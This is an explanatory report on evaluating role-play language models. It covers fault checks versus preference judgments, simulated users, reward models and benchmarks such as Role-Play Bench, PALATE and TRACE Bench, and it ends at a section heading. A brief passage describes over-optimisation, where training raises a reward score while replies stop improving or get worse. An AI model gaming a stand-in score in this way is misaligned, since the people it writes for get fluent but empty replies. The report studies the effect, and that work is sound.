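# Evaluating role-play language models when quality is a matter of preference

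## What a role-play model does and why there is no answer key

A role-play model is a language model that speaks as a described character in conversation with a user. The character may come from a film or a game, or the user may have invented it. People use these models for interactive stories, company and comfort, and the apps that offer them already serve millions, according to *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2026).

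The model plays a character described in a character card, which also describes the setting and the opening scene. SillyTavern's *Character Design*, a manual page for a role-play chat program, lists the card's usual contents: a description, a short personality summary, a scenario, a first message in the character's voice and some sample dialogue. Each message is a turn, and the whole conversation is a session. For every new reply, the program sends the model the core of the card again, along with as much of the conversation as will fit. An early model with room for 2,048 tokens (fragments of words) could fit only about three exchanges alongside a 1,000-token card. Current models can take in far more, but *ArcANE* (2026), a benchmark for role-play models, describes a widely reported failure in which the character fades into generic replies even though the model still has the whole context.

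The user is the person who takes part in the conversation, and the rater is the person who judges it. The same person may do both, but a rater often reads a transcript of a scene that someone else played.

In role-play, unlike in a short story, the user writes half of the text and can change the plot with any message, so a reply has to be worth reading and also leave the user something to do. Sessions can also be long. MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*, an account of three years of work on the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye, describes tests of 100 turns per session and reports a marked drop in conversation turns after turn 20. Users of the apps can regenerate a reply, and they do so mostly at turning points in the story, such as a confession. MiniMax takes this as a sign that they are looking for their own version of the moment. Some users must be regenerating replies because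 of plain mistakes, but mistakes would probably be spread more evenly through a session.

### One line, four replies

In an invented example, the card describes Maren Holt, 52, who runs the only ferry across a northern fjord. She talks in short, dry sentences. Her brother drowned on the crossing eleven years ago, and she does not discuss him with strangers. In the opening scene, a storm is coming in. Maren sits in the ferry hut coiling rope and tells a newcomer that no boat will leave before morning. The user, who plays the newcomer, puts a handful of coins on the bench and says, "I hear you've crossed in worse than this. What are you afraid of?"

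Four possible replies, with narration in italics and speech in quotation marks:

- Reply A: *Maren counts the coins and pushes half of them back.* "Six o'clock. That's the fare. Kettle's behind you."
- Reply B: *The rope stops moving in her hands.* "Nobody crosses tonight. And only one man on the far side would tell you that. What's he paying you?"
- Reply C: *She watches the water for a while.* "The quiet, after. When somebody stops shouting." *She turns the lamp down.* "Boat stays tied."
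- Reply D: *You laugh nervously and climb down into the boat.* "Great question! My brother and I take passengers over every night, so you're in safe hands."

A user who enjoys a slow build might pick A, where Maren gives away half the money and a hot drink but reveals nothing. B suits a user who wants trouble, because it adds an enemy on the far shore and puts the newcomer under suspicion. C suits a user who wants the character to open up a little, and almost nobody wants D.

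Real users differ in these ways. Zhu, Du and their co-workers had five volunteers chat with a role-play model for about 1,000 turns each and rate the replies as they went. A language model then used part of each person's ratings to describe what that person rewarded. The list included "slow warmth through action" for one volunteer, "bounded tension" for another and "honest vulnerability" for a third. These labels are rough, because a model wrote them from only a few dozen rated turns per person, but they would also fit A, B and C.

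It is much easier to establish what is wrong with D. The reply narrates an action that belongs to the user, brings a drowned man back to work, and sends out a boat that the opening scene has tied up until morning. For each complaint, a reader can point to the line that D violates. Defects like these, which most raters would recognise, are faults. Repetition is another common fault.

A simple program can detect some faults. Zhu and colleagues instructed every model in their tests to put speech in double quotation marks and narration between asterisks, and never to mix the two in one paragraph. A few lines of code can check whether a reply follows these rules. The same instructions forbid the model to speak or act for the user, which is harder to check with code because "you climb into the boat" breaks the rule and "you'd drown out there" does not. A person or a model has to interpret the sentence,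 but readers who understand it will mostly agree on whether it breaks the rule.

There is no comparable way to decide between A, B and C. All three follow the format and fit the stated facts, and the card doesn't specify whether the reply should convey restraint, menace or grief at this point. Voice, tension, surprise and feeling are matters of preference. This kind of quality is usually called non-verifiable because no answer key, test or rule can confirm it.

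The two kinds overlap. C hints at the brother, which a strict rater could count as discussing him and mark as a fault, while another rater could call it the best line of the four. The criteria that evaluators use overlap in the same way. *PingPong* (Gusev, 2024), a benchmark in which one model plays the character and another plays the user, has model judges score fluency, character consistency and entertainment value. Grammar errors are largely checkable, while entertainment is almost entirely a matter of preference. Character consistency involves both, since "her brother is dead" is a fact on the card and "this sounds like Maren" is an impression.

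El Boudouri, Nuninger and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built a role-play test that does have an answer key, and their method shows what such a key requires. They had a model write 3,125 characters and 18,850 scenarios, each a single message from another character. The model under test had to choose the character's emotion from a list of 13, make a yes-or-no decision, or avoid using knowledge that the character could not have. (A monk in a Russian monastery in 1125 should not know who directed *Inception*.) For the emotions and the yes-or-no decisions, anonymous volunteers supplied the key by answering in character. The researchers then dropped every scenario with fewer than three answers. They kept an emotion only if more than 55% of the volunteers chose it, and a yes-or-no answer only if more than 70% agreed. This left 9,018 scenarios.

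Part of that loss reflects low participation, and the published totals do not show how much came from disagreement. The test's design is more revealing, because El Boudouri and colleagues limited it to one reply at a time to make scoring fully automatic. They set aside conversational style and personality, which need longer exchanges to judge. In this format, Maren's scene becomes the question "Will you sail tonight?", with "no" as the correct answer. Replies A, B and C all pass and D rightly fails, but the test gives no basis for choosing among A, B and C, which is the choice a user would care about.

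### What mathematics and code have that role-play lacks

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, gives two small examples of tasks where a program can check the answer. In the first, the model must find the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The program extracts the final number from the response and compares it with 77, regardless of the model's reasoning. In the second, the model must write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and a few tests grade the function, one of which checks that it returns 55 for n = 10.

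The second case shows that answers can be checked even when many different ones are acceptable. One set of tests can confirm many different Fibonacci functions, because every good function passes and bad ones fail. Maren's reply can't be checked this way because nobody knows how to write a test that separates good replies from bad ones.

As a counterexample, Lambert gives two poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different models, and asks which is better. A reader can answer, but a program cannot confirm the answer, and the same is true of role-play. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, distinguishes two kinds of training. Tuning on preferences teaches a model taste, using a judge that is itself learned from data, while training on verifiable tasks teaches it judgment, using a program such as a unit test as the judge.

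According to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), models optimised for open-ended writing without a verifier tend to produce fluent but low-quality text. This observation is about writing in general, but the problem has at least as much room to occur in role-play, since a session consists of dozens of replies and each one can be fluent but have little substance.

### How preferences become a score

Without an answer key, evaluators and developers rely on what people prefer. Preference data are records of people's choices between replies. If a rater sees replies A and B and picks A, the record contains the character card, the conversation so far, A as the chosen reply and B as the rejected one. Lambert points out that "chosen" means better than the other reply, not correct, and both replies may be good or both bad. If another rater picks B, the two records conflict, but neither is a mistake.

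Collecting human choices is expensive, so many teams instead use a model judge, which is a general language model prompted to score or compare outputs. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (2025) includes such a prompt for role-play. It instructs the model to act as an impartial expert and to consider, among other things, character consistency, the attractiveness of the dialogue, plot progression and safety. The model has to write a short explanation and then give a number, though the prompt gives two different scales, a rating from 1 to 10 in one sentence and an integer from 0 to 9 in the next. The prompt also doesn't explain what makes dialogue attractive, so that part of the judgment depends on the model's own standard.

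Unlike a model judge, which is given instructions, a reward model learns from examples. Developers usually start from an existing language model and train it on preference data until it tends to score the chosen reply higher than the rejected one. It can then score replies that no person has rated. These scores are meaningful only as a guess at which reply the raters in the data would have preferred.

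Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses that number to change how a model writes. Lambert outlines three steps. Developers first train a model to follow requests, then collect preferences and train a reward model on them. In the last step, the first model writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The developers repeat this many times. The score is only a stand-in for what people enjoy, so training can raise it while the replies stop improving or get worse, which is called over-optimisation.

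### Free of faults and not worth reading

Suppose Maren had answered the newcomer like this: *Maren looks at you.* "The storm is dangerous. You should wait until morning." The punctuation is right, and the sentences are short, as the card asks. No dead character comes back to life, the boat stays where it is, and the user remains free to do anything. The reply passes every check that D fails, but it gives the user almost nothing to respond to.

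A scorer that only deducts for faults gives this reply the same full marks as A, B and C. An evaluator can add blandness to the list of faults, but raters will disagree about which replies are bland far more than about a dead brother. Trained scorers can share this weakness. If most pairs in the preference data compare a sound reply with one like D, a reward model can order nearly all of them correctly just by spotting errors, and its high accuracy will not show whether it can tell C from the dull reply. For every measure of role-play, we therefore need to ask when it rewards a reply for avoiding mistakes and not for being good. This matters all the more because evaluators are strongly drawn to counting mistakes. MiniMax, for example, argues that its evaluators can define failure more easily than success.

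The evaluator first collects conversations, either from real users or from a user simulator, a model that plays the user. Checks for faults usually come early because they are cheap and people agree on the results. Raters then say which reply or session they prefer, and a statistical method, most often the Bradley–Terry model, turns their votes into a ranking. Since users want different things, the evaluator has to decide whether a single ranking makes sense. Human raters are slow and expensive, so a model judge may do some of the rating, and developers may train a reward model on the votes and use its scores to train the role-play model. Someone then has to read what the trained model writes. In a live product, the evaluator can also look at user behaviour, such as how long users stay and which replies they regenerate. These measures may disagree, so the evaluator finally has to decide how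 much weight to give each one.

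## Producing the conversations to be judged

An evaluator can collect role-play writing from a model in four ways. The model can answer a single message, continue a conversation that someone else wrote, talk with a simulated user, or talk with a person. The costs rise roughly in that order.

Single replies are the easiest to produce, because each test item needs only one short generation and every model gets the same input. For Maren, the evaluator sends each model the card and the newcomer's question and collects the answers. That is enough to catch reply D, but it can't show whether what works in one reply keeps working over a longer conversation. Maren's gesture with the coins in reply A works once, but it would become a tic if she did something like it in every scene. *DynSess* (2026) scores whole role-play sessions to find problems that only appear over many turns, such as drift from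 the character, repetitive loops and poor use of memory.

### Continuing someone else's conversation

Evaluators can test longer conversations with little effort by giving the model an existing conversation and asking only for the next reply. The comparison may be unfair even though every model gets the same history, because another writer produced the character's earlier lines and language models tend to imitate the text they are given.

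Zhu and colleagues measured this effect while building PALATE, their role-play benchmark. They took five real conversations of more than 20 rounds (a round is one user message and one reply) and had the character's side rewritten in two ways. The better version was specific and responded closely to what the user did. The worse version kept the same facts and events but was more generic, more repetitive and less detailed. Neither version could add a contradiction or break character. Four models then wrote the next reply at 20 points in each conversation, and a model judge scored the replies on a five-point scale.

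Compared with replies to the original histories, better histories raised the average score by about 0.21 and worse ones lowered it by about 0.13. These figures need some care because the baseline is one shared set of 100 original replies, and none of the four models continued the original histories. GPT-5.1 beat that baseline even after the worse histories. Comparing each model's own scores after better and worse histories is cleaner. The gap averaged 0.33, ranging from 0.10 for GPT-5.1 to 0.57 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped ranks between the two conditions, but only 0.01 separated them after the worse histories, which is too little to matter.

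To check whether the judge was grading the histories rather than the replies, Zhu and colleagues kept the replies and swapped the histories that the judge saw. Replies written after dull histories scored 4.30 when the judge saw the dull history and 3.85 when it saw the good one. A good history therefore made a weak reply look worse, so most of the original effect must have come from the models writing duller replies after dull histories.

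*RMTBench* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar distortion. Five models scored on average about 4 points higher out of 100 when the earlier replies in a conversation came from ChatGPT-4o instead of from the models themselves. Averaged over English and Chinese, the gain was nearly 7 points for the small model Qwen2.5-7B and just over 1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Borrowed histories raise weak models' scores most, so they hide part of the difference the evaluator wants to measure.

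One remedy is to have each model continue a conversation that contains its own earlier replies. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models hold conversations of more than 100 rounds as eight fictional characters, with the user's questions set in advance. They cut each conversation at ten points, from the empty start to the full length, and asked separate test questions after each cut. Reusing one long conversation for a whole set of questions saves a great deal of money. But no user responds to the reply under test, so the method can't show whether that reply gave the user anything to build on.

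### Letting a simulated user talk back

RMTBench scripts only the user's side of each conversation, and the model under test writes every reply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the user's messages in advance, and human inspectors replaced the poor ones. The benchmark has 80 characters with two long dialogues each. Each dialogue joins four shorter blocks in which the user wants different things, such as advice or a chance to provoke the character. All models receive identical user messages, and testing doesn't require a user simulator. However, the scripted user cannot react to the replies. If Maren asks the newcomer "What's he paying you?", the next message may be a question about the weather.

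In PingPong, the user reacts to the character's replies. Gusev has GPT-4o Mini play the user, whom he calls the interrogator, with instructions for a situation such as convincing the character that it is a bot. The interrogator doesn't see the character card, because real users often don't know everything about a character. In an earlier version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet saw the card and both played the user and scored the replies. Gusev separated the two jobs partly to make the user more realistic and partly to save money, since the choice of interrogator affects the scores less than the choice of judge. Eight characters in eight situations make 64 conversations, which cost less than $3 per model. These contain only 288 judged replies, or four to five per conversation, so the test can't detect role-play that gets worse after an hour.

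MiniMax runs much longer sessions. In its self-play, the model under test plays both the character and the user for 100 turns, three times per setting, and MiniMax scores only the character's side. Each model therefore faces a different user, and a lively model may get a livelier partner than a dull model does. MiniMax reports statistically similar results when one fixed model played the user, but gives no figures. The comparison is also uneven because MiniMax's own model has a built-in feature for suggesting users' replies, while its competitors relied on prompts describing how users behave.

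Two models can also drift together. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which Llama 2 70B, talking to itself, drifted significantly from its persona within eight rounds. Luz de Araujo and colleagues object to having models talk to each other because an evaluator can't tell whether the length of the conversation or the other model caused the change.

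Simulated users are often too easy to please. The best evidence comes from tasks in which an AI agent helps a customer, not from role-play. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 such tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and too similar to one another, showed little realistic frustration, and gave more positive feedback than people did. As a result, the agents succeeded more often with simulated users than with real ones. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user.

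A cooperative simulated user could distort the evaluation more in role-play, because the user writes half the story. Suppose Maren says only "You should wait until morning." A simulated newcomer may well ask about the photograph on the wall, invent a rival ferryman and keep the scene going for another 30 turns, even if a real user would have closed the app. It would then be hard to tell from the transcript how dull Maren's reply was.

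Simulators are still useful for some purposes. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concluded that they can effectively replace people in testing AI assistants, at low cost, and *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.7 with human ratings for its simulators that work from user profiles. Training the simulators also seems to help. In *MIMESIS* (2026), success rates on agent tasks were off by at most 10.3 points with purpose-trained simulators and by at least 14.9 with off-the-shelf models.

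### Training a simulator on one person's chats

For PALATE, Zhu and colleagues trained a separate simulator for each of their five volunteers. Each training example pairs the conversation so far with the message the volunteer wrote next, or with a signal to quit if the session ended naturally at that point. The simulator gets no description of the volunteer, so it has to learn that person's tone, pace and habits from the chats. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They held out whole sessions, about a quarter of the material, for testing.

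The main test replays these unseen sessions, and the simulator writes a message at each point where the person wrote one. A judge model reads some of the person's real messages, the recent conversation and the two candidates in random order, then picks which candidate is real. If it can't tell them apart, it will be wrong half the time. The judge picked the trained simulators' messages over the human's 56% of the time, compared with 18% for a prompted model and 24% for a prompted model with a written profile of the person. It almost never picked messages from the simulators' base model without training, so the improvement came from training on the chats.

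A score above 50% is no better than 50%, because it means the judge often found the simulated message more typical of the person than the real one. For one volunteer, the score reached 68%. The score also depends on the judge. In a smaller test on two volunteers, the same kind of simulator scored 47% with one judge and 55% with another. Human judges would be a useful check and need not be expensive. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) had people judge Reddit and chatbot messages in this kind of test, collecting 3,600 judgments for about $2,880, or 80 cents each.

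The larger gap is that the test covers only one message at a time, after a real history. In a free session, the simulator's tenth message follows nine of its own, and small oddities could add up. *UXBench Pro* (2026) tests longer continuations of real sessions and scores wording and behaviour separately, because a simulator can sound like a user without acting like one. PALATE's volunteers also talked to only one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and gave its replies an average of 4.2 out of 5, so the simulators probably had too few examples of bad replies to learn well how each person reacts to them.

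### Talking with people

In a live conversation, the user can actually get bored. *HAL* (2026), a study of training models to sound more human, used live conversations. Its 69 participants played a doctor and chatted side by side with two models, both playing a patient from the same description. They then chose the model that felt more human, producing 326 comparisons.

The main drawback of having people hold the conversations is the time it takes. In *Reframe Your Life Story* (2025), a study of therapy chatbots, 200 people talked for at least half an hour each and averaged 30 or more turns, which suggests a pace of about one exchange a minute. PALATE's main run pairs each of 16 models with five simulated users on ten cards, twice, for a total of 1,600 sessions. If people held those sessions at 30 minutes each, they would need 800 hours. At the $15 an hour that Gusev paid his annotators,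 that would cost $12,000, not including scoring.

Live sessions can also give misleading results. Each person steers the story differently, so no two models get the same conversation, and with few participants, differences between people can hide differences between models. Participants who have agreed to talk for half an hour will also sit through a scene they would have left after five minutes at home.

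### What happens as a session goes on

MiniMax reports that after turn 20 in its self-play sessions, most models' basic writing gets worse, their plots slow down sharply, and their replies grow longer. This may contribute to the drop in real users' turns after turn 20. Users may also leave because the novelty has worn off, which is MiniMax's own explanation for shallow sessions.

Other results show no sudden drop at a particular turn. Xiang and colleagues scored ten models over 28 rounds. Mistral-Large's average score fell from 75.0 in the first five rounds to 65.3 in the last five, with most of the fall in the first 15 rounds. Qwen2.5-Max's average rose from 79.6 to 82.6. The open models generally declined, while three of the four closed ones held steady or improved slightly. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the variation among them is more important than how any particular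 model scored.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that characters faded faster when users set them tasks, such as planning a trip to Lyon, than when users asked about the characters. The replies drifted towards what the same model writes without a character, even though every conversation fitted easily into the model's context. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes one proposed explanation, that the original instructions influence the model less, relative to the later text, as the conversation grows.

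A model's replies can also fall behind human-written ones without getting worse. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025) compared a model with a human-written script over 23 turns of a negotiation exercise. At each turn, raters saw the scripted reply and one from a small Llama 3 model fine-tuned on similar exercises, while the user's lines stayed the same. Overall quality ratings started about level, but the script then gained on the model by 0.029 points per turn on a five-point scale, or about 0.6 by the end. Lu and colleagues describe this as a decline in the model's replies, but their coefficients suggest that the model's ratings stayed almost flat while the script's rose by about 0.027 per turn. Perhaps the scriptwriter was building towards a deal while the model was mostly responding to the last line.

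Turn 12 fits that reading. The customer has asked for compensation, and the scripted supplier offers a free consultant for two weeks. The model's supplier says, "We can't give discounts." Only one of 19 raters chose the model's line, which has no obvious fault but gives the customer nothing to respond to. Across all the ratings, overall quality correlated more strongly with how interesting a reply was (0.66) than with how well it fitted the context (0.57).

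The evidence is limited, though. When raters chose between the two replies, they preferred the script at 20 of the 23 turns, with no significant trend over time. The human ratings cover a single scenario, and the model had to write very short replies and saw the user's next line before writing them. A larger model in a free conversation might do much better or fail in some other way.

### How many cards, repeats and turns

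Existing benchmarks have divided their effort very differently.

| Benchmark by | Characters or settings | Sessions for each | Length of a session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gusev | 8 | 8, one per situation | 4 to 5 judged replies on average |
| Xiang and colleagues | 80 | 2 | 20 or more rounds |
| MiniMax | 100 per language | 3 | 100 turns |
| Zhu and colleagues | 10 | 10, two per simulated user | until the user quits or reaches a preset limit |

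For the same number of sessions, more cards are usually better than more repeats. Suppose two models play the same cards, and the gap between them varies with a standard deviation of 0.4 points from card to card and another 0.4 from one repeat to the next. With C cards and R repeats of each, the variance of the average gap is 0.16/C + 0.16/(C × R). Ten cards with ten repeats each give a margin of error of about 0.26 points. Fifty cards with two repeats each also make 100 sessions, but the margin falls to about 0.14. Extra replies from the same session help even less, because they share a card, a user and a history.

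Two repeats are worth running because they show how much of a result is luck. In PALATE, the two repeats ranked the 16 models almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.959. But both used the same ten cards and five simulators, so the rankings might differ with ten other cards.

A sensible plan for comparing a few models would be 50 cards, two sessions per card and 30 rounds per session. Thirty rounds are 60 messages, which is past turn 20 whether a turn means a message or a round. Ten of the cards could run to 100 rounds to catch slower decline. The evaluator should choose the scoring points in advance, such as rounds 3, 10, 20 and 30, and report each separately. Sessions that the user quits early should stay in the results. Otherwise the later averages would cover only the stories that users wanted to continue, and a model that bores people quickly would score too well.

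Every model should talk to the same simulated users. Running a second simulator on some of the cards will show whether the ranking depends on the choice of simulator. People should then play about 30 sessions with each of two or three models, which takes 15 hours and costs $225 per model at the pace and pay above. If people abandon or redirect scenes that the simulator continued, the simulated scores are too high.

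The 50 cards should come from about ten genres, because popular cards cluster around a few types. MiniMax once found too many "Domineering CEOs" in the data it used to generate training conversations, and warns that such a skew pushes a model towards aggressive characters. In a test, the same skew would favour whichever model plays CEOs best, so MiniMax samples its test settings evenly across categories. Zhu and colleagues chose ten different types of character before they saw any results. Their romance card tests the pace of growing trust, the comedy card tests improvisation, and a fantasy card tests memory and the consistency of the world. Eight of the ten characters are new, because a model's training data probably contains a great deal about Bruce Wayne but nothing about an invented character like Maren Holt. If romance makes up half of an app's traffic, the evaluator can give it half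 of the weight when averaging the scores, but this only works for genres included in the test.

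## Checking for faults, and what a clean record leaves out

Once an evaluator has collected the conversations, checking them for mistakes takes much less work than finding out what people enjoy. MiniMax makes a detailed case for building a whole benchmark this way. Until mid-2024, the company compared role-play models mainly through A/B tests, which give some users a new model and leave the rest with the old one. A single test could take a week or more. Long-term users sometimes rejected even a better model because a character they knew well suddenly sounded different. The company wanted a test it could run without users, but it had no set of correct answers to base one on.

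MiniMax's argument starts from the example of a tsundere, a character type from Japanese comics and animation who hides affection behind coldness. A user asks, "Do you like me?" A flustered "Hmph, as if!" would suit the character, and so would telling the user to stop being annoying. Different users might hope for different answers, but if the character replies "Yes, I really like you," the model has plainly failed. MiniMax therefore counts faults, since people largely agree on what makes a reply wrong even when they disagree on what makes one great.

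This holds for many faults, but the confession in the example may not always be one. If the character has slowly softened over 200 turns, the confession could be the scene the user has been waiting for. MiniMax allows for this by penalising only changes that the story hasn't prepared for. Someone still has to decide whether the story has prepared for this change, and readers won't always agree.

### What Role-Play Bench counts

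MiniMax's benchmark, Role-Play Bench, sorts faults into three parts.

| Part | What counts as a fault |
|---|---|
| Worlds | Mixed languages, heavy repetition and broken formatting; confused characters, pronouns or relationships; contradictions of earlier facts; events that the setting's physical or magical laws rule out |
| Stories | One sentence pattern used over and over, recycled plot events, a stalled plot, filler; abrupt twists and behaviour that doesn't fit the character |
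| User preferences | Speaking or acting for the user; ignoring what the user did; leaving the user nothing to answer; a poor balance between safety limits and emotional involvement |

In one kind of fault, two characters say goodbye and walk off in different directions, then carry on talking at normal volume. In another, a scene has several characters, and the stoic Adrian starts to use the trash talk that belongs to Jax, a gamer. MiniMax reports that this kind of mix-up between characters persists even in the best models.

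A judge model scores the 100-turn self-play sessions in chunks. MiniMax samples several judgments to check that they are consistent, and its staff calibrate the judge against the company's own standards. Worlds counts for half of the overall score, and the other two parts count for a quarter each.

Several of the faults under Stories are merits that a reply lacks. "Filler" means a lack of substance, and "a stalled plot" means nothing interesting has happened. Role-Play Bench might therefore catch a dull reply, which is a strength. But people can disagree about these categories as much as about blandness, and the case for counting faults depends on people agreeing about what is a fault.

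### Do cleaner models role-play better?

MiniMax says its metric "correlates closely with online performance". It gives no figure for the correlation, so nobody outside the company can tell how close it is.

M2-her, MiniMax's role-play model, ranks first overall on the company's own Role-Play Bench. It ranks fifth on the Stories part, where MiniMax praises Gemini's vocabulary and Claude's steady plots and calls M2-her's style plain. In the PALATE tests by Zhu and colleagues, it came 14th of 16. Stronger competition doesn't explain the drop, because GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 all finished below M2-her on Role-Play Bench and above it on PALATE.

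PALATE's scores for single replies suggest part of the reason. M2-her got 4.68 out of 5, the fifth-best result, for following the user's actions without taking control of them. Taking control is one of the faults that MiniMax screens for. But the model did badly on three merits, with 2.46 for richness of language, 2.56 for adding to the story and 2.62 for making the user want to continue. Only one or two models did worse on each.

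Dullness is only part of the explanation. M2-her also scored only 3.18 for keeping facts and causes consistent over a session, compared with 4.64 for GPT-5.4, so the two benchmarks' judges seem to disagree about faults as well. PALATE also required every model to write detailed narration, usually in two to four paragraphs, which puts a model tuned for brevity at a disadvantage. And MiniMax has presumably spent three years training its models to avoid the faults on its own list.

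Zhu and colleagues also compared MiniMax's criteria with human ratings. They built a rubric from MiniMax's six public dimensions and had GPT-5.5 score 1,206 replies with it. They then took 20,477 pairs in which a volunteer had given two replies from the same session different ratings, and checked whether the rubric's scores ranked the replies in the same order as the volunteer did. Averaged over the five volunteers, the orders matched 46.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

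The rubric had to be reconstructed because MiniMax hasn't released its scoring scripts, and it scored one reply at a time, whereas MiniMax's judge reads long stretches of a session. The volunteers also rated generously, so most pairs probably contained two decent replies with few faults to find. But Zhu and colleagues' own general rubric, which credits merits such as narrative contribution, did almost as badly, at 48.0%, so counting faults can't be the only problem.

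*RP-Bench*, a community leaderboard, has a stricter fault score. Each session starts with 100 points, and a judge model deducts points for every flaw, with 15 off for a fatal one. Visitors to the site also choose between two single replies, and their votes determine each model's rating. The rank correlation between deduction scores and ratings is −0.07, so the models with fewer flaws were no more popular. The leaderboard presents this as evidence that people value something the judges can't measure.

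These data are too noisy to support that conclusion. The ratings are in Elo points, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The models' ratings span only about 60 points, so the top model would beat the bottom one in about 59% of votes. Each rating has a 95% interval about 260 points wide, so noise alone could produce a correlation near zero even if voters cared a great deal about flaws. Only 11 models have both scores, so a correlation would have to reach about 0.6 to be distinguishable from chance.

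A smaller set of votes on *RP-Bench* is more informative because people read whole 12-turn conversations before choosing, and the votes cover 20 models. A judge model's overall quality scores correlate with these votes at about 0.5, which is unlikely to be due to chance. For the deduction scores, which count flaws, the published tables imply a correlation of about −0.25 using each model's average and about 0.08 using its median. Neither of these two correlations can be distinguished from zero, and each model's rating rests on only 26 to 65 votes.

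The gap between average and median comes from sessions that collapse. DeepSeek V4 Pro has a median of 46.5 points but averages only 19.4, because one of its eight sessions scored −177 while the other seven averaged about 47. Voters ranked the model third. A collapsed session matters to the user who gets it, but the average makes the model look consistently poor when it is usually fine and occasionally disastrous.

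The leaderboard's flaw list also includes matters of taste. Claude Opus 4.6 loses points most often for purple prose, recycled description and narrating emotions. Some readers come to role-play for lush writing, so counting it as a flaw favors one preference over another.

### Clean because nobody looked

A model can have few recorded faults because the conversation never tested it. *TRACE Bench* (2026), a benchmark from Kuaishou GameMind Lab, turns each character card into a fixed checklist. Another model then plays the user and steers the conversation towards items that haven't come up, without revealing that it is running a test. One card describes Mateo Vilar, an accounting director at the Port of Barcelona who insists on clean books. The simulated user is a distant cousin who wants him to release a shipment today and deal with the tax later. This request tests whether Mateo gives in,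 which a friendly chat about the family would not do.

The lab applied this method to 95 of M2-her's conversations from Role-Play Bench. It drew up 1,112 checklist items from the characters' descriptions and counted how many the conversations had tested. After 102 messages, they had tested 73.7% of the items, and the lab had found 24 failures. The lab then had its own simulated user talk to M2-her, which played the same characters. This user tested all but one of the items within 65 messages and found 185 failures. M2-her failed about 3% of the tested items in the original conversations and 17% under probing.

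In one of the original conversations, MiniMax's judge gave M2-her an average of 99.5 out of 100, although only five of the nine checklist items had come up. The character had mafia secrets and knew the names of demons, but the conversation had drifted to an old photograph.

The higher failure rate under probing should also be read with care, because *TRACE Bench* fails an item after a single breach, however well the model behaves afterwards. Real users rarely cross-examine a character, and a fault that never appears in ordinary play does them little harm. Free conversation is the way to measure how often users would run into a fault, while probing tests what happens when they push. The verdicts look reliable, since seven people checked 600 of them and the majority agreed with 93%.

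The results of even a thorough test depend on who asks the questions. When the lab reused lines of questioning that had exposed failures before, all 26 models scored lower on character consistency, by an average of 8.5 points. GLM-5 lost the least and rose from joint eighth to first. M2-her leads Role-Play Bench but came 13th overall in the main test, so its lead doesn't carry over even to another benchmark that mostly checks for compliance.

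In an earlier version of *TRACE Bench*, a model could get credit for text it didn't write. Every conversation began with a fixed opening, and 19% of the first-round verdicts cited only that opening as evidence. The lab removed it. Most character cards need an opening, so an evaluator who uses them should make sure that the checker ignores it.

The role-play test by El Boudouri and colleagues has a different weakness. In its 241 scenarios about knowledge that the character couldn't have, a program only looks for forbidden keywords, so a model can pass through ignorance, and even an empty reply would pass. GPT-4o passed only 5.8%. As the twelfth-century monk, it told his visitor that Christopher Nolan had directed *Inception*, which would spoil the scene for almost anyone. Llama 3.2 1B, a far smaller model, passed 48%, although it matched the volunteers' yes-or-no decisions only 30% of the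 time. It may have passed more often because it knew fewer of the forbidden facts.

### Fewer inventions, duller replies

Every specific detail in a reply could contradict something. If cautious models make fewer errors because they include fewer details, ranking by faults will favour them. *FURINA* (2025) scores role-play quality and one kind of fault separately, which offers a way to check this.

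A judge model scores quality by comparing each reply with one that GPT-4.1 wrote for the same scene, and the reply earns points only if it is at least as good. A second model checks for faults by counting how often the judge's explanations mention a hallucination, meaning an invented fact or a contradiction of the context. The results below are for characters who speak Chinese. "Reasoning" means that the model writes out its thought process before it answers.

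| Model | Quality score (0–100) | Hallucinations, newly invented characters | Hallucinations, established characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.5 | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.0 | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet with reasoning | 46.3 | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.1 | 5.1% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 69.1 | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.8 | 7.7% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 73.4 | 3.4% | 3.1% |

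GPT-4o has the fewest hallucinations and the lowest quality score of all the models in the Chinese test, including those not in this table. *FURINA* attributes this to a conservative style. Ranking the models by hallucinations alone would put GPT-4o first.

Reasoning raised the quality scores of all three Qwen3 models that *FURINA* tested, but also raised their hallucination rates in both English and Chinese. In English, Qwen3-32B's score rose from 14.8 to 27.3, while its hallucination rate for established characters rose from 6.7% to 13.7%. *FURINA*'s results only partly support the general trade-off it describes between performance and reliability. With reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet barely changed in English and hallucinated less in Chinese. DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 on both measures in Chinese, and OpenAI's o3 had the best quality score in English with hallucination rates below 2%.

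Higher quality doesn't have to mean lower accuracy, and models released since 2025 may do better on both. But an evaluator can't infer one measure from the other, because a low fault rate can come from a skilled model or from one that takes no risks. The hallucination rates are also indirect, because they include only what the judge mentioned while deciding which reply was better.

### When the duller reply wins

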